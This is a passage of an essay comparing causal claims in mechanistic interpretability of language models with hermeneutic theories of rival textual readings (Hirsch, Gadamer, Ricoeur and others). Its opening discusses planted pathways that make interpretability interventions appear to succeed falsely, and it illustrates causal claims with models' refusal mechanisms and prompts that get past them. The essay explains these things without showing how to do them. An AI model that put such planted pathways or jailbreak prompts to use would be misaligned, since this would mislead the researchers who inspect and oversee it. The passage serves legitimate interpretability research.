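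Searching for the most effective intervention made the problem worse. In models with the more detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. For subject–verb agreement, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2, probably because the natural signal there is strong, but it was higher in the larger models.

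A better check is to examine what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen restrict each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs that give the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. The check worked well at identifying false successes when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

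In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions failed this check. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement failed the check, although nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases.

The low rate is reassuring about ordinary interventions, but it does not settle the 2023 dispute, because the check almost never detects the unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also intervened on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had recommended working there because they expected fewer illusions, and their warning mainly concerned directions inside MLPs.

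### Which causal claims carry over to new cases?

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask when a result should hold beyond the prompts researchers tested. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question and illustrate it with models that refuse harmful requests.

Claims about refusal can be associational, interventional or counterfactual. An associational claim is that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations. A probe that predicts refusal from those activations supports the claim, but the layer may not cause refusal. An interventional claim is that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. An experiment can show this under the tested conditions, but the model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may not survive a new jailbreak. A counterfactual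 claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim generalises to a new setting only if the evidence rules out alternatives that would behave differently there. Researchers should therefore state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. For instance, a direction that makes a model more polite might be a variable the model uses for politeness, a mixture of several concepts, or a shortcut that works only on the test prompts. Trying the direction on different kinds of text and checking what else it changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

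They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This estimate is rough because it depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can suggest a counterfactual claim, although many researchers may mean only that a probe can read the information.

Caution about counterfactuals needs some qualification for neural networks. A doctor cannot give the same patient both treatments at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the effect of that change directly. Interpreting the effect is harder, since an ablation can also trigger self-repair and a patch can activate a hidden pathway.

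In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) write that activation patching assumes, among other things, that the network has no dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out such assumptions.

### Interventions that separate rivals

An intervention can distinguish between rival explanations only where they predict different results. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares three accounts of how a language model answers questions such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" To find "tea", the model might look up the fourth clause (positional), look for the clause containing "Tim" (lexical), or follow a pointer to "tea" that it set up earlier (reflexive).

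In a careless test, a researcher would run the network on the same text with the question "What does Ann love?" and patch the activation from the end of that text into the original run. All three accounts predict "ale", which is the drink in the first clause (the positional account), what Ann loves (the lexical account) and the word that the pointer picks out (the reflexive account). The patch could succeed every time and support whichever account the researcher had in mind.

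Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead took the activation from a rearranged text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" When they patch it into the original run, each account predicts a different word:

| Account | What the patch carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
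| None (the patch has no effect) | nothing relevant | tea |

"Pie" is also the answer to the rearranged question, so the patch may simply have carried over a finished answer. The researchers ran a separate experiment to rule this out.

Earlier studies, mostly of texts with two or three clauses, had favoured the positional account. In texts with 20 clauses, the positional account predicted the model's answers well when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it predicted only about 20% of them when the patch pointed to the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the one the positional account predicted. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A model that combines all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the language models' predicted probabilities.

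## How have theorists of textual interpretation judged between rival readings?

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, grew out of disputes about what scripture and laws mean. In the nineteenth century, German scholars extended it to texts of every kind. One of its oldest problems is that two careful readers can each account for every word of a text and still disagree about what it means.

In the 1960s, theorists disagreed about whether rules could settle which reading is right. Emilio Betti, an Italian legal historian, and E. D. Hirsch, an American professor of English, believed that a reading can be correct, and they wanted rules for judging whether it is. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that no rules could guarantee a true understanding, and that people who looked for them were mistaken about how anyone understands anything.

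### The hermeneutic circle

Readers need some idea of a whole text to understand its words, but can form that idea only from the words. Theorists call this the hermeneutic circle. Suppose a friend writes, "Don't drive through town. The bank has collapsed." A reader who thinks the message is about a landslide will picture a riverbank. If the next sentence is "People are queuing round the block for their savings", the reader will realise that the bank is a business that has run out of money.

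Here the circle did no harm, because the third sentence didn't fit the mistaken reading and so exposed it. A mistaken idea of the whole is dangerous when the reader can use it to explain every part.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, the hermeneutic circle means that interpretation has no secure foundation. Readers start with assumptions about the whole text and its parts, and keep revising both. Friedrich Schleiermacher, who founded modern hermeneutics in the early nineteenth century, asked interpreters to study both the language of a text and the mind of its author, a task he considered infinite. Wilhelm Dilthey later wanted hermeneutics to protect the validity of interpretation from arbitrariness and scepticism. In the 1920s Martin Heidegger, Gadamer's teacher, extended the circle beyond texts. He argued that people approach every situation with expectations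 formed by their own life and time. If so, every reader starts with assumptions, and those assumptions differ from century to century.

### Betti's canons and his complaint

Betti followed Dilthey in wanting to defend validity. He set out four canons, or rules, for interpreters:

- Autonomy: judge the text by the standards of the mind that produced it, not by your own purposes.
- Coherence: use the whole to clarify the parts and the parts to clarify the whole.
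- Actuality: rebuild the author's thought in your own mind, drawing on your own experience.
- Correspondence: bring your outlook into harmony with the text, and set aside prejudices that get in the way.

Betti's rule of actuality shows that he thought readers need their own interests and experience to understand a text, but he denied that these become part of what the text means.

Betti complained, most directly in a short German book of 1962, that Gadamer had erased this distinction and left no way to tell a correct interpretation from an incorrect one. They disagreed most clearly about law. In *Truth and Method* (1960), Gadamer took the judge as a model for all interpreters, because a judge understands a law by applying it to a present case. Betti objected that a historian can work out what a repealed Roman statute meant without applying it to anyone. Gadamer answered that the historian,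 too, starts from what the law means today and has to work out how the original situation differed.

Gadamer also wrote to Betti that he was not proposing a method but describing what always happens when people understand something. This answers the charge that he had offered a bad method, but not Betti's question about correctness, because the same things happen when a reader misunderstands a text.

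### Meaning and significance

Hirsch, who drew on Betti, made the most detailed case for correct interpretation in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). His argument depends on separating a text's meaning from its significance. Meaning is what the author meant by the words. *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976) defines significance as that meaning in relation to something beyond the text, such as another period, another reader or a different set of values. When a play seems newly relevant after a war, its significance has changed but its meaning has not. The distinction also appealed to theologians. Leschert's *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind* (1992) says it is in many cases an author's most effective defence against subjective interpretation.

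Hirsch appealed to the author's intention because words alone allow too many meanings. "That's a great idea" can be praise or sarcasm, and only the speaker's intention determines which. But he limited meaning to what the author's words can convey to others under the conventions of the language. The meaning of a lie, for example, includes what the liar asserts but not the liar's private knowledge that it's false.

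Hirsch accepted that nothing in the nature of a text forces readers to use the author's intention as their standard, and he described the choice as an ethical one. He argued that a discipline that aims at knowledge needs a fixed object that its members can be right or wrong about, and that the author's meaning is the only practical candidate.

Critics also doubted that meaning has to be fixed. Andrew Marvell, a seventeenth-century poet, wrote of a "vegetable love" that would grow vaster than empires. In his time "vegetable" meant growing like a plant, but modern readers may think of cabbages. Hirsch pointed out that to discuss this contrast, a critic must first distinguish what the word probably meant in the poem from what it means now. First Things' *Meaning and Significance* replies that this requires only the ability to think in terms of both periods at once, not a fixed meaning.

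Hirsch's general answer to such critics was that people constantly recognise the same thing in changed surroundings, and could not cope with the world otherwise. He added that a theorist who denied that any interpretation could be correct had once told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's own writings. The story is a fair point against anyone who thinks all readings are equally good. It is weaker against someone who thinks some readings are better than others but none is final, since that person can still object to a bad one.

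### Guessing and testing

Hirsch divided interpretation into two stages. A reader first guesses what the author meant, and there are no rules for guessing well. Critics then test the guess against its rivals. This second stage, which Hirsch called validation, can be methodical. Nobody can check the author's meaning directly, so the result is always a judgement of probability. Hirsch thought interpreters reason here as natural scientists do, by devising tests to choose between hypotheses.

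Hirsch (1960), in *Objective Interpretation*, an article that he reprinted in the 1967 book, gives four criteria for such tests:

| Criterion | What a reading has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Use only meanings that the author's language allowed | Taking Marvell's "vegetable" to mean cabbage |
| Correspondence | Account for every part of the text | Calling a poem cheerful but ignoring its bleakest line |
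| Generic appropriateness | Suit the kind of text it is | Finding the hints of casual conversation in a scientific essay |
| Coherence | Make the parts fit together in their context | Accepting "dark with excessive bright" in a textbook on plant diseases |

The phrase in the last row comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where it makes sense as a description of God's dazzling robes. In the textbook, a sensible reader would suspect a misprint for "blight". Whether the words are coherent therefore depends on their context.

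Hirsch admitted in a footnote that generic appropriateness is an unreliable test, because a reader can easily mistake the genre. Usually several readings pass the first three tests, so the reader has to choose between them by their coherence. But coherence alone isn't enough, because it depends on a context that the reader has inferred from the text. A reader who misunderstands the whole will interpret each part to fit that misunderstanding, and every rereading will seem to confirm it. Hirsch observed that students often cling to misreadings for this reason. Their readings are perfectly coherent, so a teacher can say only that they are probably wrong.

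To get out of the circle, Hirsch tested the context as well. An interpreter has to show that the assumed context is the most probable one, using whatever is known about the author's attitudes, culture and habits of language. This evidence can come from outside the text, but Hirsch argued that it only helps to check whether a reader has found the meaning and doesn't become part of it.

### Two readings of a poem by Wordsworth

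Hirsch's main example is "A slumber did my spirit seal", an eight-line poem by William Wordsworth. In the first stanza the speaker recalls having no fears for a woman or girl, who seemed beyond the reach of time. In the second she is dead, and can no longer move, see or hear:

> Rolled round in earth's diurnal course,
> With rocks, and stones, and trees.

The critic Cleanth Brooks read these lines as an expression of horror. The speaker is shocked at how inert she is, now that the earth's daily rotation whirls her around among lifeless objects. F. W. Bateson thought that the poem rises to a kind of grandeur, and that "Lucy is actually more alive now that she is dead" because she has joined the life of nature. (Critics call her Lucy after the woman in several of Wordsworth's other poems.)

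Hirsch used the two readings against the critic René Wellek, who had suggested that the best interpretation is the one that includes the most. A follower of Wellek could try to reconcile Brooks and Bateson in three ways:

- Brooks's reading includes Bateson's, because the horror cancels any hint of comfort.
- Bateson's reading includes Brooks's, because the final affirmation overcomes the horror.
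- Each has found half of an ambivalent poem that expresses both feelings.

Hirsch rejected all three proposals. Brooks and Bateson agree about many of the poem's parts but emphasise them differently, and emphasis is part of the meaning. The poem cannot mainly express both horror and comfort. If it gives the two feelings equal weight, as the third proposal holds, Brooks and Bateson are both wrong. Hirsch concluded that when two readings emphasise the same elements differently, at least one of them must be false. He denied that an ambiguous poem can mean whatever a reader likes, but not that poems can be ambiguous.

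Both readings are coherent, so Hirsch asked which context is more probable. Most people associate the death of someone they love with inconsolable grief, and the poem doesn't mention heaven. Both points favour Brooks. But Hirsch argued that around 1799 Wordsworth probably saw rocks and trees as deeply alive and death as a return to nature. He therefore judged Bateson's reading somewhat more probable, although he thought Bateson overstated it and paid too little attention to the line about her lack of motion and force. Brooks might still be right, since a poet can depart from his usual attitudes.

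In the 1967 book Hirsch explained how to weigh such evidence. A critic places the poem in a class of similar cases and asks how common the disputed trait is in that class. A narrower class is better evidence if it has enough members. Suppose 90% of English poems about a dead woman offer no consolation, but Wordsworth's speakers find some consolation in seven of ten poems about death and nature from the same years. The large class favours Brooks, but Hirsch would give more weight to the small one, which favours Bateson, because its poems resemble the disputed poem more closely.

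In *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics*, Pettersson objects that Hirsch offered very little biographical evidence for his claims about Wordsworth and misdated the poem, which Wordsworth most likely wrote in late 1798. He also points out that Hirsch praised Bateson for consciously reconstructing the poet's outlook, although Bateson, like Brooks, had argued from the text.

These criticisms apply only to how Hirsch carried out his method, and Pettersson goes on to supply better evidence. In "Tintern Abbey", written less than six months earlier, a spirit "rolls through all things", including the ocean, the air and the human mind. Wordsworth also describes the earth's "diurnal round" in a skating scene in *The Prelude*, where the motion has nothing horrible about it. Pettersson accepts a qualified version of Bateson's reading.

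The literary theorist P. D. Juhl, who also defended the author's intention, reached a similar conclusion from the phrase "in earth's diurnal course". He argued that the phrase suits gentle motion better than violent motion, so Wordsworth more likely meant gentle motion. Pettersson complains that Juhl infers the intention from the words, as Juhl's opponents would have done. But the words are evidence of the intention, and Hirsch thought they are usually the best evidence. The inference goes wrong only if a critic then uses the intention as independent support for the reading it came from.

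### Gadamer's case

Gadamer argued that readers can understand a text only because they bring prejudices to it, using "prejudice" in its old sense of a judgement made in advance. When people receive a letter, they normally assume that it makes sense and that its news is true. They start to wonder about the writer's peculiar opinions only when something seems wrong. A reader with no expectations about language, poems or death could not understand Wordsworth.

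Prior judgements can be mistaken. Gadamer tested them by whether they survive further reading, and he wrote that arbitrary ones "come to nothing in the working-out". Hirsch would reply that many arbitrary ones do survive, as his stubborn students show. Gadamer's better answer is that readers learn about their assumptions when a text from another time challenges them, and that distance in time can help filter out the misleading ones.

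Gadamer also argued that the meaning of a text always goes beyond what its author intended. A reader thinking about modern wars might learn from the ancient Greek historian Thucydides that sensible arguments are often not enough to stop a war. Hirsch would count this lesson as part of the text's significance, not its meaning. Gadamer thought readers can't first extract the meaning and then relate it to their own concerns, because those concerns already affect which questions they ask and which passages seem important. He therefore held that understanding a text produces new meaning and does not simply reproduce the author's thought.

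Hirsch could accept that present concerns guide a reader's attention. A new plague may lead a historian to study an old one, but it doesn't change what happened in the old one. Gadamer needs the stronger claim that present concerns also shape what the reader finds. That claim is plausible for emphasis, since critics seem to disagree about which parts of a poem are central partly because different things matter to them. It is less plausible for the old sense of "vegetable", which readers can settle with a dictionary.

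Gadamer's third point was that method does not guarantee truth. A scholar can follow every rule and still miss what a text is about, since following rules doesn't reveal which questions are worth asking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* stresses that he opposed only the idea that method and science cover all truth, not method or science themselves. He thought truth is first of all an experience that changes a person, as a great work of art can, and that truth established by method depends on this deeper kind.

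Hirsch pressed Gadamer to say which principle decides who is more nearly right when two people read the same text at the same moment and disagree. Their place in history can't explain the difference, since it may be the same for both. Gadamer insisted that interpretations still make a claim to correctness, and that a reading fails if the details don't fit the whole. But Hirsch had already argued that two incompatible readings can both pass this test.

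### Madison's criteria for a Gadamerian reading

The philosopher Gary Madison sided with Gadamer but thought Hirsch's question deserved an answer. He argued that appealing to the subject matter itself isn't enough, because supporters of every reading can do that. In a paper first given in 1980 and included in *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity*, he lists ten principles for judging between readings and illustrates several with passages from Gadamer.

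A good interpretation should be coherent, take account of the author's work as a whole, and bring out a central problem that makes the separate works intelligible. It should deal with all the questions it raises, and those questions should come from the text itself. It should respect the historical context and normally agree with what the author says. It should also normally agree with established interpretations, or explain why they are inadequate. It should suggest new questions, and later readers should be able to extend it without contradiction.

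Madison compared these principles to ethical norms, which guide people in making and defending a decision but can't be applied mechanically. He modeled interpretive argument on rhetoric and law rather than the natural sciences. A court appeals to accepted norms when it decides a case, and its decision may change how people understand those norms. He thought the same happens in interpretation. He rejected Hirsch's sharp line between guessing and testing because a reader can use the same principles both to form an interpretation and to defend it.

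Madison expected Hirsch to object that his list of principles is too general to settle anything. The objection has some force, because the principles can conflict and Madison gives them no weights. A bold new reading, for example, may suggest many questions but contradict every established view. For the Wordsworth poem, though, the principles support much the same conclusion as Hirsch's criteria. Both readings are coherent, but the poet's other work and the historical context favour Bateson's. A critic would make the same comparison with "Tintern Abbey" whether citing it as evidence of the author's intention or as part of the author's whole work.

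The theoretical disagreement is sharper. In an earlier essay, *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity*, Madison argued that a fixed meaning in the author's mind is useless as a standard because no critic can ever compare a reading with it. He concluded that it's also meaningless to say that a reading is probably close to it. Hirsch had already replied to the first claim that an interpreter can understand an author without being certain of having done so. The second claim doesn't follow either, because detectives and historians often judge how probable it is that a dead person had a particular motive, even though they can't check.

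Madison instead held that a true interpretation is simply one that the community of interpreters accepts, usually because it seems the most fruitful. This account describes how scholars behave, but makes it hard to say that a whole community has misread a text. Madison could reply that a misreading will fail when later readers try to extend it. However, a community might spend a long time extending a mistaken but fruitful reading.

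### Ricoeur: several readings can survive

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, writing mainly in the 1970s, shared much of Gadamer's outlook but said, in remarks that Madison quotes, that the hermeneutics of Heidegger and Gadamer had sacrificed the concern for validation. Ricoeur adopted Hirsch's two stages without Hirsch's fixed object. A written text can reach readers whom its author never imagined, and the author is not there to correct them. Readers therefore have to guess, above all at how the parts fit together and which matter most.

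Argument can show that some guesses about a text's meaning are more probable than others. Ricoeur compared this to a court case, in which lawyers weigh conflicting evidence without mathematical proof. Unlike a court, which must eventually reach a verdict, critics can always reopen the debate. He concluded that a text allows more than one reading, but not just any reading.

Hirsch's argument about emphasis is a problem for this position, because two readings that emphasise different things can't both be correct accounts of what Wordsworth meant. Ricoeur can answer that a text offers more than its author's meaning, and that different readings may bring out different sides of the text, as an object looks different from different angles. This answer works when the readings are compatible. But when they contradict each other, as Brooks's and Bateson's do about the poem's main effect, both may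 have survived criticism only because the evidence is too weak to decide between them.

### Føllesdal: interpretation as hypothesis testing

In 1979 the Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued that the hermeneutic method is the hypothetico-deductive method applied to meaningful material, such as texts and actions. Interpreters propose a hypothesis, work out what follows from it together with their other beliefs, and check whether the consequences fit the evidence.

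His example was the Strange Passenger in Henrik Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*, who appears to Peer on a ship and asks for his corpse. Critics have taken the Passenger for death, dread, the devil or Ibsen himself, among others. Each hypothesis makes some lines less surprising. Death would want a corpse, and dread would ask whether Peer has ever truly felt dread. Ibsen would know that nobody dies in the middle of the fifth act, which the Passenger tells Peer when Peer is afraid of drowning. A critic can compare how many lines each hypothesis explains and how many extra assumptions it needs to explain the remaining lines.

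Madison objected to Hirsch's version of this idea, arguing that even in science no single experiment can decisively confirm or refute a theory, so critics can't expect decisive tests of readings. This is a good reason not to expect certainty, but Føllesdal and Hirsch didn't claim certainty was possible. A hypothesis can lose support gradually as it needs more and more special assumptions.

The hermeneutic circle raises a more serious difficulty. A critic who thinks that the Passenger is the devil may hear his jokes differently as a result, and then the jokes are not independent evidence for that reading. Scientists have a similar problem, since they rely on theories to interpret their measurements. In both cases it helps to look for evidence that supporters of the rival hypotheses would describe in the same way. The date of a poem or the older sense of a word is usually evidence of this kind,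 while the tone of a line often isn't.

### What counts as progress?

Hirsch thought that interpretation progresses when critics converge on a meaning that does not change. He wanted literary study to be a shared and progressive discipline, in which critics state the assumptions behind their readings so that others can check them. A newly found letter by Wordsworth could make Brooks's reading more probable than Bateson's, but it would change only what critics believe about the meaning. Betti also believed in an original meaning that interpreters try to recover, though he did not expect them ever to finish.

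Gadamer thought that later readers, if they understand a text at all, understand it differently from earlier readers, though not necessarily better. He saw progress as a conversation in which readers find answers to new questions in a text and discover assumptions they didn't know they had. Madison added the requirement that a new interpretation explain what was wrong with the ones it replaces. Without some requirement like this, readers could keep producing new interpretations without correcting any of the earlier ones.

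On Ricoeur's and Føllesdal's accounts, critics can make progress by eliminating worse readings, even if they never agree on the best one. But the number of readings may not fall, because critics keep inventing new ones. In 1991 Brian Caraher published a book on Wordsworth's eight lines that defended three different readings. One reverses the grammar of the opening line, so that the speaker's spirit seals the slumber, and the poem becomes a cold-blooded confession of murder. Pettersson admits that this may seem far-fetched, but critics who want to eliminate it still have to say which words it fails to explain.

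## How far does the comparison between networks and texts hold?

A critic who wants to rule out one of Caraher's readings can only point to the words of the poem and to other facts about Wordsworth, whereas interpretability researchers can change the network and run it again. The researchers still end up with rival accounts, partly for reasons that theorists of hermeneutics would recognise.

Most authors who apply hermeneutics to AI study the text that models produce. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) surveys this work, including Pinell's argument, based on Gadamer, that language models have not acquired natural language. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) uses the hermeneutic circle as a guide to evaluating models' outputs, both in general and in particular contexts.

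Milco, a blogger who admits to knowing little about how language models work inside, applies such ideas to the mechanism itself. He treats mechanistic interpretability as a problem of translation and cites Gadamer and the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Joshi and colleagues also cite Quine and Davidson. None of these authors makes the comparisons with Hirsch that follow.

### Where the comparison holds

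Researchers interpret the parts of a network through a view of the whole, as readers do with a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of neuroscience to argue that understanding what a part does requires knowing what it contributes to the behaviour of the larger system. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small seemed only to work against the right answer until McDougall and colleagues studied it outside the indirect object task.

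Hu and colleagues want researchers to expect such revisions. They recommend treating even the choice of what to study, such as neurons, circuits or patterns across many neurons, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers can exclude the neurons that individually respond to information about a task and still read that information from the remaining neurons as a group. A study of only the responsive neurons would have missed this.

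Human concepts also shape what researchers find. Milco argues that any description selects some aspects of a thing and ignores others, so the criteria researchers use to choose a decomposition determine which one they get. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a technical example in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are rarely active and combine linearly, even though the method seems to find features without human guidance.

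Gadamer thought that readers discover their assumptions when a text doesn't fit them. In the Othello case, the failure of linear probes could have revealed the assumption behind the labels "black" and "white", but researchers recognized that assumption only when a second team tried other labels.

In both fields, a coherent account can be wrong. Mechanistic Validity's 2026 online list of criteria, *Interpretive Validity*, treats the coherence of an explanation and the exclusion of alternatives as separate tests. In one of its examples, an attention head has weights suited to copying names, and ablating the head damages performance on the indirect object task. These two results fit together, but interchanging the information that the head supposedly carries does not have the predicted effect, so the explanation needs revising. Even if all three results had agreed, a different circuit might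 have fitted them too. Hirsch's students made a similar mistake when they treated the coherence of their reading as proof that no other reading was possible.

Finally, several accounts can fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting a network to a first meeting with speakers of an unknown language. A word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical, and behaviour alone may not show which.

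Philosophers of science call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. It is temporary if the deciding evidence is merely missing, and permanent if no possible evidence could decide. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the temporary kind with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

### What researchers can do that critics cannot

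A researcher can change one thing in a network, keep everything else the same, and repeat the experiment as often as necessary, whereas nobody can find out what Wordsworth would have written if he had thought of nature as dead matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a network are exact, and that researchers can intervene on any part of it at any moment. Much of the underdetermination in interpretability should therefore be temporary.

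Méloux and colleagues checked every subnetwork but did not run every possible experiment, so the many explanations that passed are not a clear counterexample. At least some of them would fail a stricter test that researchers could run today. In the hand-built XOR network, for instance, reading neuron R directly reveals the error in the smallest circuit.

Researchers can inspect all of a network's weights, but this separates networks from texts less than it seems, because critics can also read every word of a poem. Critics can't inspect the author's mind, and a network has no such hidden source. Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers who know every formal property of a network still do not understand it.

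A network also has no author whose intention could settle what a part such as attention head 10.7 means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the subject of hermeneutics as human actions, texts and other meaningful material, and it isn't obvious that a network's weights belong on this list.

Activations are a closer match to texts, since they can represent things. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal pattern) from its content (what the pattern stands for). Two teams might agree that a certain direction affects a model's answers but disagree about whether it stands for a statement's truth or for how often people make that statement. Their disagreement resembles a dispute about the meaning of a word. Researchers can make progress on it without an author to consult, by testing the direction on true statements that people rarely make and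 false ones that they often repeat.

### What could take the place of the author's meaning?

Hirsch argued that critics need a fixed object to be right or wrong about, and he chose the author's meaning. For a network, that object could be the weights, the training objective or the causal structure.

The weights are fixed, but they correspond to the words of a text rather than to its meaning, and Brooks and Bateson read the same words. An appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the most literal explanation of a network's answer, a full record of the arithmetic that produced it. This record always exists and formally proves that the output follows from the input, but it is far too long to help anyone understand why.

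The training objective is the closest thing to an intention, because people chose it. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict the next word, and that objective does not specify how to find an indirect object. Networks with quite different mechanisms can also meet the same objective equally well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews research on this problem, known as the Rashomon effect, and notes that even a perfect explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

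Milco comes close to using the training objective as a standard for interpretations. He suggests that developers decided what they cared about when they trained the model, and that the same criterion selects the interpretation. But an explanation of a network should also cover its mistakes, which the objective only penalizes. The 2022 indirect object circuit, for example, does not account for most of GPT-2 small's errors.

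The best candidate for a network's counterpart to an author's meaning is its causal structure, meaning how each part would respond to each possible intervention. This structure is the same for every researcher, and an explanation can be wrong about it. Researchers can also experiment on it directly, which they can't do with an author's meaning. Hirsch had to give ethical reasons for judging interpretations by the author's meaning, but mechanistic researchers can say that causes are what they set out to explain.

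Even so, causal structure settles less than Hirsch wanted his standard to settle. He counted emphasis as part of a poem's meaning, but a causal structure has no emphasis. It includes every effect of every neuron, however tiny, so researchers must decide which effects to report and for which inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Researchers can use the causal structure to show that an explanation is false, but it doesn't determine which of several true explanations they should give.

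### Two descriptions of a spring

Physics has a standard example of two theories that look different but do not conflict. Suppose a weight of mass *m* hangs on a spring of stiffness *k*. It is a distance *x* from its resting position and moves with velocity *v*. The Lagrangian form of mechanics starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*²

Its general rule is that ∂*L*/∂*v* changes over time at the rate ∂*L*/∂*x*. Here ∂*L*/∂*v* is *mv* and ∂*L*/∂*x* is −*kx*, so mass times acceleration equals −*kx*. The Hamiltonian form replaces velocity with momentum, *p*, and starts from the sum of the two energies:

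*H* = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*²

In the Hamiltonian description, *x* changes at the rate ∂*H*/∂*p* = *p*/*m*, and *p* changes at the rate −∂*H*/∂*x* = −*kx*. Mass times acceleration again equals −*kx*. Substituting *p* = *mv* converts either description into the other without loss, so both give the same predictions for every experiment, including one that changes the spring.

Now suppose another physicist thinks the spring gets stiffer as it stretches, so that the force is −*kx* − *cx*³, where *c* is 1% of *k*. At a displacement of 0.1, the two forces differ by only 0.01%, so a team that never stretched the spring further could accept either account. At a displacement of 5, they differ by 25%. The two accounts contradict each other, and a change of notation can't reconcile them.

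Joshi and colleagues use Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry in different numbers, to make a similar point about harmless differences. The toy network from the dispute over subspace patching is another example, because a full description in terms of its first two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, agrees with one in terms of their sum *s* and difference *d*.

By the same test, the clock and pizza formulas would contradict each other if they described the same network, because they predict different scores. The accounts of addition in language models are a mixed case, because descriptions in terms of rules and waves can be rewordings of each other, but descriptions in terms of a lookup and a rotation are not.

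Explanations that differ without contradicting each other are probably rarer for networks than the spring example suggests. A mechanistic explanation also specifies where in the network each step happens, and researchers can measure the activations there. Two explanations that predict the same outputs still contradict each other if they predict different activations in the same place.

### Recovering an explanation from the network

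Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain definite but implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They start from the idea that a network can handle new inputs only because training has captured regularities in the data. These regularities summarise the data, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. They use "ur-explanation" to mean the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

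On this view, an explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stricter standard than the usual circuit score. Progress means a closer match, so a later explanation can correct an earlier one even if both predict the same outputs. This position is the closest of the three to Hirsch's.

The longer version of the paper defends the hypothesis with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. The paper applies this argument to both networks and researchers' explanations of them. A network that predicts new cases well has probably captured some real structure in the world, and an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, including under interventions, probably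 resembles what the network does.

The argument gives good reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately true. It gives much less reason to think that there is only one, which the paper asserts in a single sentence. Someone using *s* and *d* would predict the toy network's activations as well as someone using *h*₁ and *h*₂. The full record of the network's arithmetic would match every layer perfectly, so faithfulness alone is no reason to prefer an explanation that people can use. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), discusses the qualities that make one explanation better than another.

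Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and goals. This is consistent with a fixed target, since two maps of one city can serve different travellers. A more serious weakness is that the network might rely on "alien concepts" that people can't grasp. They conjecture that people can understand everything important in such a network's behaviour, or in a weaker version most of it, but they offer no argument for this "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".

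Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that such explanations exist. They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, a much smaller model should have sufficed. Any short account would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

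The errors that the 2022 indirect object circuit missed give some support to the point about unusual cases. But the argument from file size applies only to attempts to explain a whole model at once. An account of one behaviour can be short because it ignores nearly everything else the model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a disappointing record. In one case, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse after a slight change to the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across many neurons, which they use to adjust traits such as honesty. This approach may well be more practical, but it does not avoid underdetermination. A direction that makes a model more honest could also combine several concepts, or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

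### Several explanations for several purposes

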